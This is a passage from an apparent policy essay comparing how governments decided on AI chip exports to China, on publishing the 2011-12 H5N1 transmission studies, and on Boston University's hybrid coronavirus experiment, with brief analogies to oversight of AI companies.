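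That reason may have been sound. A group quoted in Fidelity's *Nvidia faces $5.5 billion charge as US restricts chip sales to China* claimed that the Chinese company Tencent had already installed H20s in a facility for training a large model, very likely in breach of existing controls on supercomputers. If so, classifying the chip correctly had not been enough, because the restriction applied to how a customer used it. But the government published no evidence of its own, so outsiders could not tell whether it had found misuse, had changed its mind about memory bandwidth, or was responding to political pressure. Senator Elizabeth Warren had written to the commerce secretary to complain about reports that he had paused a plan to restrict the H20, according to Value the Markets' *Tech shares fall after Nvidia says new US controls on exports*.

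Nvidia expected to lose up to $5.5 billion on inventory and purchase commitments. Bloomberg's *Nvidia Sees $5.5 Billion Hit From Trump China Curbs* (2025) described the H20 line as explicitly designed to comply with the earlier rules. A company that stays within a published limit has some claim to advance notice when that is no longer enough. Unlike an AI company contesting its model's classification in the EU, Nvidia had no right to respond to a draft decision before it became final.

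The government needs some power of this kind, because any formula leaves gaps that companies will find. But the same letter could have set out the new criteria for everyone, instead of leaving other chipmakers to infer them from a competitor's filing.

### From a 15% share to a 25% duty

The government reversed itself within months. Becher reports in *Trump Lifted the AI Chip Ban on China* that the administration assured Nvidia in July 2025 that it could resume shipments of the H20. In August, Nvidia and its rival AMD agreed to give the government 15% of their revenue from such sales in China. The payment did not make the chips less useful in a supercomputer, so officials had either come to think the risk was smaller than they had said in April or decided to accept it in exchange for something else. They did not publish an assessment showing which.

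On 8 December, President Trump announced that the United States would also allow sales of the H200 and AMD's MI325X in return for 25% of the sales, according to JD Supra. The H200 has the same processor as the H100 but more and faster memory. Introl's *BIS Reverses Course* gives the H200's speed as 989.5 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, so its TPP is 15,832, nearly seven times that of the H20.

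The rule that followed on 15 January 2026 left the threshold unchanged, so the H200 still needs a licence. The rule changed how officials review applications to send such chips to China. Previously they applied a presumption of denial, meaning they would normally refuse. According to the text in the Federal Register (2026), they now decide case by case when the chip's total processing performance (TPP) is below 21,000, its memory bandwidth is below 6,500 GB/s and the exporter meets a list of conditions.

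The government seems to have set the new limit to fit two existing chips, whereas Nvidia had designed the H20 to fit an earlier limit. AMD specifies one of the two, the MI325X, at 1,307.4 trillion 16-bit operations per second, which gives it a TPP of 20,918, 0.4% below the new limit.

The government imposed the 25% as an import duty, under a proclamation that Covington's *US Commerce Department Revises License Review Policy* (2026) dates to 14 January. The Constitution forbids taxes on exports, which probably explains why the chips have to pass through the United States. A manufacturer in Taiwan makes them, Nvidia imports them and pays the duty, and only then can it send them to China. Chips shipped to China directly from another country do not qualify for the more favourable review.

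This arrangement also gives the government a financial interest in approving licenses. If the duty applied to the full sale price, the government would earn $250 million on every billion dollars of sales it licensed and nothing on sales it refused. A company that assesses its own AI model has a similar conflict of interest.

### What the laboratory tests

Every shipment under the January rule must go through an independent laboratory before it leaves the United States. The laboratory must be headquartered in the country, have no ownership or financial stake in any party to the sale, and earn only its testing fee. It selects and measures a sample from each batch, then certifies that the chips' TPP, memory bandwidth, memory capacity and link speed are no higher than the exporter stated. The Bureau can disqualify a laboratory "at any time and for any reason".

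These terms are stricter than any American law requires for tests of AI models. But chips are easy to measure, and Nvidia would gain little from lying about a specification that its customers can check. The test could still catch a batch of faster chips sold under the wrong name.

The more doubtful claims are about customers and supply. An exporter must certify that:

- the sale will not delay orders from American customers or take manufacturing capacity away from them
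- China will receive no more than half as much of the product, measured by TPP, as customers in the United States have
- the chips are not for military use, and no prohibited party will have remote access to them
- the buyer has adequate physical security and screens its own customers

The laboratory checks none of this. The Bureau promised to routinely confirm relevant parts of the certifications, using whatever methods it considers appropriate, but much of the information about a buyer has to come from the buyer.

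The New York Times later investigated some of the customers. Times of AI's *NYT* (2026), a summary of that investigation, describes New Matrix, a company founded 17 months earlier that the Commerce Department had cleared to assemble H200 servers. Its listed address in Beijing was an empty shell with wires hanging from the ceiling. Corporate records linked two of its main owners to an investment firm that the United States had put on its trade blacklist in 2024. The newspaper had earlier found an apparently unused office at the address of another approved company.

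Two visits to listed addresses raised doubts that a laboratory test of the chips could not have raised, though an empty office does not prove that a company is a front. The Bureau replied that it carefully reviews every application for national security risks, and pointed to $324 million in penalties in 2025 and more than 90 new enforcement officers in 2026.

The review may also have been hurried. The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China* cites three anonymous sources who said that Jeffrey Kessler, the head of the Bureau, had pressed staff to approve H200 sales faster. Officials are entitled to want quick decisions, but such pressure could weaken the independent judgment that the Bureau's staff are supposed to provide and that a company's own staff may not.

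### Approved by Washington, refused by Beijing

On 19 November 2026, a committee of the House of Representatives released licensing records that the law normally keeps confidential. The Bureau had approved the export of more than 879,000 Nvidia and AMD chips to China between December 2025 and May 2026, out of 3.4 million that companies had asked to sell, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Records Show Approvals for More Than 879,000 AI Chips for China* (2026). The approved buyers included Alibaba and Tencent, both of which the Department of War lists as Chinese military companies. The listing does not show that either company meant to use the chips for military purposes. Officials evidently had to decide that neither would, but the records did not include the officials' reasons.

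Even after approval, exports of the H200 had been "minimal" as of July, Kessler told Congress (AsiaOne, *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips*, 2026). China was issuing its own import licences case by case, and companies had to keep most of their permitted purchases outside the mainland (James, *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*, 2026).

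On 17 November Colette Kress, Nvidia's interim chief executive, announced that the company was no longer shipping H200-generation chips to China. It had sold $2.4 billion worth in the previous quarter. She gave no reason and did not say whether the halt was permanent (Reuters, *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China*, 2026). About 600,000 H200s remained in Hong Kong because Beijing had withheld approval for large-scale imports. Nvidia had left Chinese data-centre sales out of its forecast (Betz, *Nvidia halts China AI chip shipments despite US approval*, 2026).

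The US government loosened its chip export controls in January, then tightened them the day before Kress spoke. The new rule requires a licence to export advanced chips if the exporter knows they will go into a data centre, anywhere in the world, that provides a significant amount of computing to companies based in China or another country under an American arms embargo. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) gives the threshold as a combined TPP of 12,000,000, or about 758 H200s (12,000,000 ÷ 15,832). The same rule formally rescinded the dormant control on model weights.

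Counting all the chips in a data centre gives a better measure of what a customer can do than the speed of one chip, but it is harder to apply. The exporter has to know who will rent the computers, and the rule treats separate sites as one if their operators link them closely enough. Data centres that already serve such customers above the threshold have 90 days to obtain a licence. Morrison Foerster considers some of the government's claims about the legality of these data centres' past business contestable.

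In January 2025, after it emerged that the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC had made chips that ended up in Huawei's processors, the government introduced a rule that factories must presume an advanced chip is controlled. The presumption applies unless the chip's designer has official approval or the factory can rebut it in another permitted way. The November rule also removed some of those other ways, depending on where the designer is based. For these chips, the government no longer relies on the designer's own classification, and doubt counts against the sale. Anthropic's old rule on biological weapons assigned the burden of proof in the same way.

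It is less clear who decided to issue the rule. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) attributes the text to the Treasury and the National Security Council, which advises the President. Agencies rarely announce that others wrote their rules. The Bureau may have wanted to give credit, but the statement reads more like an attempt by the Bureau to distance itself from the decision.

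### The arguments for selling and for refusing

In a Bureau of Industry and Security statement, Kessler defended the January rule by arguing that controlled sales of the H200 would "strengthen the American technology ecosystem". Trump also cited jobs, manufacturing and the benefit to taxpayers, according to ArentFox Schiff's *BIS Relaxes Export License Review for H200 Chips to China and Macau*. The government defends the controls by arguing that advanced computing would help China's military and its AI companies, and that the United States should keep its lead. Both arguments can be reasonable, but they imply different limits, and the government has acted on both within the same year.

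Jensen Huang, who ran Nvidia until November 2026, had argued for years that controls would encourage Chinese alternatives and shut American companies out of the market, as Fortune (2025) reported. Beijing's refusal to let in most of the H200s gives his argument some support, because China now prefers to build up its own chip industry. The refusal also weakens the case for selling. If Beijing is determined to replace Nvidia, sales will not keep China dependent on American chips for long, and they will supply it with computing power in the meantime. A better test of Huang's argument would be whether Beijing would have made the same choice without American controls, but nobody can observe that.

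Chinese companies have also had access to better chips than they could import. Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026) reports that every leading Chinese model shows signs of training on Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips, which the United States bars Nvidia from selling to China. An export lawyer quoted in the article thought the training might have taken place in data centres outside China. If that is right, the limits on individual chips restricted where the chips were located more than who used them, a problem the November rule is meant to solve.

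The industry's strongest complaint about the procedure is that it is unpredictable. Nvidia could establish in minutes that the H20 was under every published limit, but it could not know whether it would be allowed to sell the chip in April, in July or the following year. Companies commit billions of dollars to a chip long before they sell it, and competitors who received no letter have to guess where the real limit is. Officials can answer that a fixed limit encourages companies to design another chip 1% below it, and that uncertainty discourages them from designing so close to the limit.

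If the government had to publish the criteria from each "is informed" letter within a fixed time, it could still act quickly, and other companies would know what the limits are. Officials could leave out secret evidence about particular customers. In 2022 they issued a public rule only six weeks after their letter to Nvidia. The H20 letter also set a limit based on memory bandwidth, but the first general rule to use memory bandwidth for whole AI chips came nine months later. That rule used a threshold of 6,500 GB/s, far above the H20's 4,000, to decide which chips would get a more lenient review.

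## The bird flu papers of 2011 and 2012

Nobody can be sure what an experiment on a virus will produce until someone has done it, whereas a laboratory can measure a chip before anyone exports it. In 2011 two research groups made the H5N1 bird flu virus spread through the air between ferrets. Governments asked whether the results were too dangerous to publish only after the experiments were done. An American advisory board recommended withholding the details but changed its mind three months later. The Dutch government treated one of the papers as an export that needed a licence.

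### Criteria without a procedure

H5N1 rarely infects people and spreads between them even more rarely, but about 60% of those known to have caught it have died. Ron Fouchier of the Erasmus Medical Center in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka of the universities of Wisconsin-Madison and Tokyo wanted to know whether the virus could gain the ability to spread easily among mammals. They used ferrets because flu affects them much as it affects humans. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH), the government's medical research agency, funded both groups. Both made viruses that spread between ferrets, and Fouchier announced his result at a conference in Malta in September 2011. *Principals, Agents, and the Intersection between Scientists and Policy-Makers* quotes him as calling his virus "probably one of the most dangerous viruses you can make".

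In 2007 the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB), a committee of experts that advises the US government, had proposed criteria for recognising such work. It listed seven kinds of "dual-use research of concern", which is legitimate research that other people could directly misuse to cause serious harm. The H5N1 studies fell into at least two of the seven categories, according to NTI's *Between Publishing and Perishing*. But as *Why has Not There been More Research of Concern?* recounts, the proposal was still waiting for an official response when the papers arrived in late 2011, so no one had the job of applying the criteria.

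Officials had considered safety before the work began. Koos van der Bruggen, who helped to develop the Dutch code of conduct on biosecurity, discussed the case in Arms Control Law's *Understanding the Dutch export licence requirement for publishing life science research* (2015). He said the Rotterdam laboratory had upgraded its containment for the project and nobody had accused Fouchier of breaking a rule. Those rules covered work inside the laboratory, while the later dispute was about what readers might do with the results. Fouchier had also sat on the advisory board for the code of conduct. Van der Bruggen explained that the code was meant to make scientists think, and that they could not use it to determine whether a particular experiment was acceptable.

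Van der Bruggen also said the researchers were surprised by their success. Their surprise only partly explains why nobody ruled on the work in advance. The board's definition covers research that can reasonably be anticipated to yield dangerous knowledge, and the project's purpose was to find out whether H5N1 could become transmissible through the air. A reviewer could have asked what should happen if it could, without having to predict the result.

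Asking early whether research was dual-use need not have taken much effort. *One Study, Two Paths* (Holtcamp, 2012), a journalist's account of the dispute, reports that NIH investigators screened 3,444 research progress summaries from 2009 and flagged about 100 (2.9%) as possibly dual-use.

### December 2011: publish the conclusions, withhold the details

Accounts differ on how the papers reached the board. Enemark (2017) writes in *Influenza Virus Research and EU Export Regulations* that Fouchier submitted his paper to the journal *Science*, which referred it to the NIH, and that the NIH passed it to the board in October. Susan Ehrlich, a retired judge who sat on the board, recalls in *H5N1* (2014) that White House security staff saw both papers and raised concerns with the Department of Health and Human Services, which then consulted the board. Both accounts may be true. Either way, the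 board reviewed the papers because someone chose to ask it, and by then the experiments were over.

On 20 December 2011 the government announced the board's unanimous advice that the journals should publish the general conclusions but leave out the methods and other details that would let someone repeat the experiments. In an article reprinted in the National Academies' *Perspectives on Research with H5N1 Avian Influenza* (2013), the board's members judged the potential harm to the public to be "of unusually high magnitude" and greater than the benefit of full publication. They called their recommendation unprecedented in the life sciences. In 2005 the board had agreed that journals should publish two papers on the virus that caused the 1918 flu pandemic.

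The board had no legal authority over publication, as *The Evolution of United States Governance Policies for Research Using Pathogens* explains. The health department agreed with its advice and passed it on to the authors and editors as "non-binding". In 2005 the same department had asked another journal not to publish a paper on the vulnerability of the milk supply to a toxin, and the journal published it anyway. This time the editors accepted the advice, but those at *Science* wanted a written plan for giving the withheld details to responsible scientists who needed them. The government said it was working on a way to do so.

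Paul Keim, the board's acting chair, told New Hampshire Public Radio (2012) in February that the board had always considered its recommendations a first step and, "if anything, just putting out an alert". That resembles Google's alert thresholds for AI models, which call for further investigation. But the December advice also kept the papers out of print while others investigated.

### A voluntary pause and a meeting in Geneva

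On 20 January 2012, 39 flu researchers, including Fouchier and Kawaoka, announced a 60-day pause. They would stop experiments that made highly pathogenic bird flu more transmissible in mammals, and stop working with the H5N1 viruses that already spread between ferrets. The NIH and other American agencies agreed to observe the pause. It lasted a year, until 40 researchers declared it over in January 2013, according to CIDRAP News' *NIH panel supports stronger safeguards for H5N1 research*. The researchers gave up a year of work they wanted to do, but they also decided when the pause began and ended.

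The World Health Organization (WHO) convened 22 people in Geneva on 16 and 17 February to discuss the two papers. CIDRAP News' *WHO H5N1 study group extends moratorium, calls for full publication* (2012) reports that they included Fouchier, Kawaoka and representatives of the American institute that had funded their work. IP-Watch's *WHO group keeps lid on bird flu lab results* (2012) adds that journals, bioethicists, directors of flu laboratories and countries that had supplied the virus took part. The WHO asked the participants for practical solutions and told them not to debate the broader concerns about the research.

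After reading the full and shortened versions under tight security, the participants concluded that withholding the details was "not viable". Nobody had a system for sharing the details with the people who needed them, and building one would require international agreement on security, access and liability. Some participants also argued that knowledgeable scientists could work out the missing details. The group preferred full publication after a delay to explain the research to the public and review its safety.

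These practical objections were strong, whoever made them. In December the American government had promised a way to share the details, and it still did not have one. But the objections showed only that the compromise would fail, not that publishing everything was safer than publishing nothing. Many of the people who expressed a preference between those two options had a stake in the decision.

### The board votes again

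The board met again on 29 and 30 March 2012. It had revised versions of both papers, unpublished data on how H5N1 was behaving in nature, and a classified security briefing. Members also questioned the authors and heard from flu experts, public health officials and journal editors. They voted unanimously for full publication of Kawaoka's paper, and 12 to 6 for publishing Fouchier's once some scientific points had been clarified.

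The main dispute was over how dangerous Fouchier's virus was. In January, board members had written that one team's virus spread efficiently between mammals while remaining highly pathogenic (likely to cause severe disease). NSABB's *Findings and Recommendations* (2012) records how they split on this and other questions in March.

| Question about Fouchier's paper | Majority | Minority |
|---|---|---|
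| Could someone soon misuse the information? | Apparently not | Yes, "immediately and directly" |
| Was the virus both highly pathogenic and able to spread through the air? | Apparently not | Apparently yes |
| Would the data help to track the virus in nature? | They might, given new field data | Probably not much in the near term |

The majority also worried that other countries would see the United States as hiding health information, which could damage cooperation against a pandemic. Scientific American's *Biosecurity Board Recommends Publication of Mutant-Flu Studies* reports Kawaoka's explanation that members had come to better understand the implications for public health.

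The board attributed its reversal to the additional information. Outsiders cannot easily check this, because some of the data were unpublished and the security briefing was secret. Charatsis, in *Setting the Publication of «Dual-use Research» Under the Export Authorisation Process*, suspects that the authors had revised the papers only lightly, removing some terminology and emphasising the benefits. If so, the board changed its mind in large part because of explanations of experiments it had already reviewed, and those explanations came from the authors, who knew the experiments best but also wanted to publish.

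Some members had another reason to change their votes. Ken Berns, a member of the board, told Holtcamp that officials "couldn't make redaction work" and that no agency was willing to take it on. According to Maher, in *Bias Accusation Rattles U.S. Biosecurity Board that OK'd Mutant Flu Publications*, officials had in effect removed that option before the meeting, leaving a choice between full publication and none. A member who preferred redaction to full publication, and full publication to none, would have voted to withhold the details in December and to publish them in March without changing their estimate of the risk. The 12 votes therefore do not show that 12 people had decided the paper was safe.

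Counting votes also hides how much doubt remained. Suppose the six dissenters each thought there was at least a 50% chance that the paper would enable misuse, and the other 12 put the chance at zero. The average would be about 17% (6 × 50% ÷ 18), well above the 5% cutoff that applies if wrongly publishing is nineteen times as bad as wrongly withholding. But that ratio is harder to defend here, because wrongly withholding the data could also lead to deaths if it left countries less prepared for a natural pandemic. At 17%, withholding is better only if wrongly publishing would be more than about five times as bad. The board gave no such figure, and its members may have disagreed about the ratio as much as about the virus.

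The board's advice was not binding. On 20 April the NIH's director, Francis Collins, announced that he and the health secretary accepted it. The final American decision therefore came from the department that had paid for the research. *Nature* published Kawaoka's paper in May, and *Science* published Fouchier's in June.

### Osterholm's complaint

Michael Osterholm, one of the six dissenters, sent the NIH a six-page letter on 12 April that soon leaked. He wrote that the agenda and speakers for the March meeting had been "designed to produce the outcome that occurred". His main objections appear in CIDRAP News' *NSABB member says officials stacked deck for board's H5N1 decision* (2012), published by the research centre he directs:

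- The experts who discussed how easily others could repeat the work did similar research themselves, so the board's decision would affect them.
- Nobody involved in frontline monitoring of H5N1 spoke, although the value of the data for monitoring was a main argument for publication.
- The security briefing was one of the most "useless" he had ever heard, and did not cover careless researchers who might repeat the experiments without proper precautions.

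Osterholm thought officials had been looking for a way out of a dilemma instead of carefully weighing risks and benefits, though he said he was not alleging a sinister motive. Fouchier had told the meeting about a further result not in his paper, and Osterholm expected the same problem to return with the next manuscript. Ehrlich, who had also voted against publishing Fouchier's paper in full, said the letter made "very valid points".

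Amy Patterson, the NIH official responsible, replied on 25 April. According to CIDRAP News' *NIH rejects charge it slanted the H5N1 agenda for NSABB* (2012), she wrote that her staff had sent members a draft agenda on 21 March and found no comments from Osterholm. She said that an official from the Department of Agriculture and a senior WHO official had brought expertise in monitoring the virus, and that many members had called the security briefing thorough and helpful. She also said that the board itself consisted of disinterested experts, chosen to give impartial advice.

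Osterholm also said he had recommended experts whom the NIH did not invite, but Patterson said the NIH had received no names from him. Neither published account shows who was right.

Patterson's reply is fairly convincing on whether the NIH set out to rig the meeting, but weaker on whether the evidence was balanced. Members had eight days to comment on an agenda written by an agency that had funded the research, and a board of experts from many fields may still need outside advice on a specialised question. Michael Imperiale, another board member, wrote in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* that the value of the data for monitoring was one of the most contentious issues (Imperiale, 2012). Someone who monitored the virus in the field could have helped the board to judge that value.

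A different agenda might not have changed the result, since three of the 12 would have had to switch sides just to produce a tie. But neither the board nor the public can know how members would have voted after hearing from speakers without a stake in the outcome.

### A scientific paper as an export

The American debate surprised the Dutch government. Dutch officials saw an export licence as "the only instrument available", according to slides from a 2015 Geneva meeting, published by the UN's disarmament office, UNODA (2021). EU rules control the export of technology for producing certain dangerous pathogens, including highly pathogenic H5 bird flu. *Science* is an American journal, so sending it the paper counted as an export. Enemark says this was the first time a European government had required a scientist to get an export permit before submitting a manuscript to an international journal.

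Fouchier argued that his work was basic science, which the rules exempt. GBH's *Bird flu scientist has applied for permit to export research* (2012) reported that he considered submitting the paper without permission, but he could have faced up to six years in prison. He applied under protest on 24 April 2012. The government had discussed the risks and benefits with scientists and security experts at a closed meeting the day before, and a minister granted the licence on 27 April, according to news reports collected by KFF. The licence had no conditions.

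The Dutch procedure had a clear advantage over the American one because it let the government forbid publication. But like the American procedure, it offered only two options, allowing the whole paper or blocking it. Enemark proposes a third, a permit to send the findings only to selected recipients. That would address the legal problem, but someone would still have to build a system for sharing the findings, which the American government had failed to do.

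The law was also hard to apply to publication. Van der Bruggen thought that a scientist who published in a Dutch journal might formally need no licence, even though readers everywhere could see the paper within minutes. Applying the rule consistently would require officials to review many papers. Charatsis cites an estimate by the European Society for Virology that Dutch scientists publish about 100 papers a year containing information on listed pathogens.

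### What the courts settled about basic research

The Erasmus Medical Center challenged the licence requirement in court. The EU rules exempt basic scientific research, which they define as work done mainly to gain new knowledge of fundamental principles and "not primarily directed towards a specific practical aim or objective". Fouchier argued that he was studying the principles that govern how flu spreads through the air. He also invoked the exemption for information in the public domain, because his methods and the relevant mutations were already in the scientific literature.

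The government replied that even if the project's overall aim was fundamental, its individual experiments had practical aims. It also argued that known methods could produce new results, and that the journal's acceptance of the paper showed that these results were new.

In September 2013 a district court in Haarlem ruled for the government. It held that judges should read exemptions narrowly because the rules exist to prevent the spread of weapons. It found that showing how to make a flu virus transmissible between mammals was a practical goal and that the results were new. The court accepted that licensing could harm science by delaying publication, but gave priority to security. It also held that scientists have no right to decide for themselves whether their work is basic research, according to CIDRAP News' *Dutch court affirms limit on publishing H5N1 findings*. A chip exporter, by contrast,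 ordinarily makes the first classification itself.

The court was right to be wary of letting researchers exempt themselves, but its reading of "practical" leaves little of the exemption. Almost every experiment aims to make something happen, even in research that nobody would call applied. The word "primarily" in the definition suggests that the purpose of the whole project should count for more than the goal of each step. But Van der Bruggen noted that Fouchier had at other times described the work as a way to prevent bird flu or find vaccines, which weakened Fouchier's case.

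In the summer of 2015 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal annulled the ruling without deciding any of this. Fouchier had received his licence without restrictions, so winning could not have improved his position. The court held that there had never been a case to hear, and that a ruling's possible importance for future papers did not create one.

The exemption for basic research therefore remained as unclear as it had been in 2012. The Dutch government believed that the litigation had vindicated its approach, but the only judgment in its favour no longer stood. Van der Bruggen said the common opinion was still that scientists needed to ask for a licence. To get a ruling, a scientist would have to be refused a licence or go to court before applying, and most would rather publish in three days than spend years proving they didn't need one. A government that grants every licence can therefore keep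 the requirement in place without a court ever reviewing it.

### Advice at the end of an experiment

By the time the American board first met on the papers, the viruses already existed and Fouchier had announced his result at a conference. The board could influence only how much more information became public. Before the experiments, a reviewer could have asked for a safer design, required a plan for handling a dangerous result, or advised against funding the work. The board wrote in March 2012 that officials should identify such problems early in the research, rather than when a manuscript is ready for publication.

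While the work was under way, the researchers and their funder benefited from delay, because they could carry on until someone ruled. Once the papers were ready, each month of deliberation delayed publication, so the researchers had good reason to want a quick decision. An AI company has a similar incentive if it must wait for an outside review before releasing a model, but not if it can release the model first.

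On 29 March 2012, while the board was meeting, the government issued a policy that required agencies to review research they funded on 15 pathogens and toxins, including highly pathogenic bird flu. Later American rules extended this approach. The policy dealt with the timing problem but still left agencies to review the research they themselves funded.

Ehrlich wanted to replace the board with a presidential commission that had its own staff and budget and could call meetings, choose witnesses, and set its own agenda. The agency that funded a study would have only a limited role in discussing it, because an agency has an interest in promoting research it considered worth funding. This would have addressed most of Osterholm's complaints, since the NIH would no longer have chosen what the experts heard.

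The Royal Netherlands Academy of Arts and Sciences proposed a permanent commission that scientists could consult at any stage of a project. The Dutch government rejected the idea in October 2014, saying that its export control and biosecurity offices already had the expertise. The academy regretted the decision, and van der Bruggen objected that both offices were part of the government and so not independent.

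Such a commission could be independent and still lack the power to decide. Ehrlich expected agencies to defer to hers, but left open whether its guidance should control their funding decisions, who would hear appeals, and how anyone would enforce the result.

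## Boston University's hybrid coronavirus and the rules on enhanced pathogens

The American advisory board voted on the H5N1 papers in 2012, after the viruses had been made. In 2017 the US health department adopted a framework that requires a special review before the department funds an experiment likely to produce a more dangerous pathogen. In 2022 researchers at Boston University reported making a hybrid coronavirus in an experiment that had not gone through that review. People disputed whether the virus counted as "enhanced" and who should have decided that before the experiment began, but not how many mice it had killed.

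### One hybrid and two parents

The Omicron variant of the COVID-19 virus causes milder disease than the original strain. Mohsan Saeed, a virologist at Boston University, and his colleagues tested whether the reason was Omicron's spike, the protein the virus uses to enter cells. They put Omicron's spike on an early strain of the virus and infected mice that are highly sensitive to COVID-19 with the hybrid. The hybrid killed 80% of the mice, while Omicron killed none and the early strain killed all of them, according to CBS News' *NIH probes whether Boston University COVID experiments should have triggered review*. The hybrid was still deadly with Omicron's spike, so the spike could not be the main reason that Omicron is mild.

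Under the 2017 framework, a pathogen counts as enhanced if someone has made it spread more easily or cause more severe disease. That definition is hard to apply to a virus made from two strains. The hybrid was far more lethal than Omicron but slightly less lethal than the early strain. The *Daily Mail* reported a new deadly strain with an "80 percent kill rate", and the university replied that its research had made the virus less dangerous.

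The university had some reason to compare the hybrid with the early strain, since the hybrid was that strain with a different spike. But its claim that the hybrid was less dangerous went further than the evidence. The laboratory's director, Ronald Corley, said in *NEIDL Researchers Refute UK Article about COVID Strain* (2022), published in the university's research magazine, The Brink, that the early strain kills 80 to 100% of these mice. The hybrid killed 80%, which is within that range.

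The difference could also be chance. Suppose each group had ten mice, so that two survived the hybrid and none survived the early strain. If the two viruses were equally deadly, both survivors would be in the hybrid's group about 24% of the time (45 ÷ 190). The same calculation for the hybrid and Omicron gives a probability of about one in 2,800. With groups of that size, the experiment would be good evidence that the hybrid was deadlier than Omicron in mice, but weak evidence that it was milder than the early strain.

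Tom Inglesby, who directs the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, proposed a different comparison. He told Zimmer and Mueller (2022) of the *New York Times* that an experiment needs review if it could produce a strain more transmissible or more virulent "than exists in nature". This avoids having to choose a parent, but it can miss a dangerous combination. In the following invented example, the hybrid spreads as well as Omicron and is nearly as lethal as the early strain:

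| Virus | People infected | Share who die | Deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early strain | 1,000 | 1.0% | 10 |
| Omicron | 3,000 | 0.2% | 6 |
| Hybrid | 3,000 | 0.8% | 24 |

A hypothetical hybrid could kill more people than both its parent viruses together without spreading better than the more transmissible parent or being more lethal than the deadlier one. The mouse deaths in the Boston experiment don't show how well the real hybrid would have spread among people. Jesse Bloom, a virologist at the Fred Hutchinson Cancer Research Center, thought the real hybrid was unlikely to pose a serious threat if it escaped, because the coronavirus was already everywhere and had evolved far beyond the variants in the experiment.

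### Who had approved the work

The university's Institutional Biosafety Committee and the Boston Public Health Commission, a city agency, had both approved the research. The NIH requires such committees, and this one includes scientists and local residents. Boston University's *September 2025 IBC Meeting Minutes* (2025) describe it as overseeing compliance with federal, state, city and local rules. Few universities face a second local check like the commission's. The commission also requires the committee to hold a public meeting every year, which gives residents at least one chance to ask questions.

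A spokesperson told CBS News, however, that the city's commission had approved a protocol the scientists submitted in March 2020, about twenty months before anyone identified Omicron. After the outcry, the commission said it was checking whether the work had followed the protocols.

The university had also made it simpler to study new variants. Its *Research Compliance Guidance on the Use of SARS-CoV-2 Variants*, written in March 2021, let scientists apply to the biosafety committee without specifying which variants they would use, unless the risk or the required level of containment changed. Scientists who already had approval kept an inventory of variants and notified the biosafety officer, who passed the information on. The stated reasons were that variants were no more hazardous to handle than the original virus, and were not dual-use research of concern because they "exist in nature".

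That is sensible for a sample taken from a patient but less so for a hybrid built in a laboratory, although similar hybrids have also evolved in the wild. The university says the committee reviewed and approved the experiment, so the guidance does not show that the committee overlooked it.

A biosafety committee mostly considers whether a laboratory can do the work safely. The Boston team worked at biosafety level 3, the second-highest level of containment, with interlocking doors and filtered air. Federal reviewers also consider whether the experiment is worth the risk and whether a safer one would answer the same question. So if the federal framework applied, local approval was not a substitute for federal review.

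### What the NIH wanted to know

Emily Erbelding, a division director at the NIH's infectious disease institute, was asked whether the university should have told her agency about the plans. She replied, "We wish that they would have, yes", according to a letter from House Republicans (2022). The Hill's *NIH looking into Boston University's COVID-19 research* reports that she said officials would have discussed the experiment in advance and, if it met the definition, could have sent it for departmental review.

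The university said it had no duty to disclose the experiment because it had paid for the work itself, using NIH grants only for tools and equipment, and because there had been "no gain of function". It added that it would have stopped at once and reported any evidence that the virus was gaining function. But this safeguard also depends on which strain the virus is compared with. When the mice died, a scientist watching for a virus deadlier than Omicron would have stopped, but one watching for a virus deadlier than the early strain would have continued.

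The first reason was stronger, because the framework covered research that the health department funds. But Corley conceded in Offord's *US Agency to Look into Project on Modified Coronavirus* that "it is a murky world". Federal guidance was vague about what scientists must disclose after receiving a grant, and Zimmer and Mueller report that officials did not generally apply it to experiments conceived later. Erbelding was describing what a considerate grantee would do, but probably no rule required it.

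Senator Blackburn's office was harsher, concluding that wishing grantees would communicate their plans "is not an acceptable NIH research oversight program". This is a fair criticism of the system, whatever one thinks of the experiment.

### Five grants in the acknowledgements

The NIH said it was examining whether the experiments should have triggered a federal review. The letter it sent the university on 20 October, *Preprint with Dr. Mohsan Saeed as corresponding author* (Lauer, 2022), was narrower. In it, the NIH's deputy director for outside research asked why the paper had cited five NIH grants and whether it should have, and gave the university five days to answer.

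Waters (2022), the university's head of research, replied on 25 October that the scientists should not have cited three of the five grants. In her view, the study did not directly arise from those three and was outside their scope. One, a grant to study another of the virus's proteins, had helped pay for the system the team used to build the hybrid. Work under a grant to a research centre in Florida had produced a method for assembling such viruses, and the third grant had supported shared human cells. She accepted the other two citations, which were for laboratory instruments, and promised a corrected paper.

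Neither letter discusses whether the hybrid was enhanced. The university's answer supported its position that the framework did not apply, so no one had to settle which parent to use. *Nature* published the study in January 2023. That month, *Coronavirus 'chimera' made in lab shows what makes omicron seemingly less deadly* (Achenbach, 2023) described continuing confusion over who had funded the study and whether it needed more oversight.

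Waters may well have applied the NIH's guidance on citations correctly. But the generous acknowledgements in the first version of the paper helped outsiders see that federal money had paid for some of the tools. If scientists respond to the guidance and this case by acknowledging fewer grants, outsiders will find it harder to notice the next such experiment.

### The chain of decision in the 2017 framework

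An investigator seeking federal money designed the experiment and wrote the proposal. The investigator's institution reviewed the experiment's safety. Under separate rules on dual-use research, the institution also assessed certain risky experiments and drew up plans to reduce the risks. The funding agency then decided whether the proposal was "reasonably anticipated to create, transfer, or use enhanced potential pandemic pathogens". If the agency decided it was, a group of experts from across the health department reviewed it.

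*Public Health Preparedness* (2023), a report by Congress's audit office, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), lists the criteria for that last review. The reviewers had to judge, among other things, that the benefits justified the risks, that no equally effective method was safer, and that the laboratory could respond quickly to an accident. Their recommendation did not bind the funding agency, which made the final decision and reported it to the department and the White House.

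The funding agency therefore decided whether the departmental group saw a proposal, and could then reject the group's advice. The group could not call in a proposal that the agency had decided not to refer.

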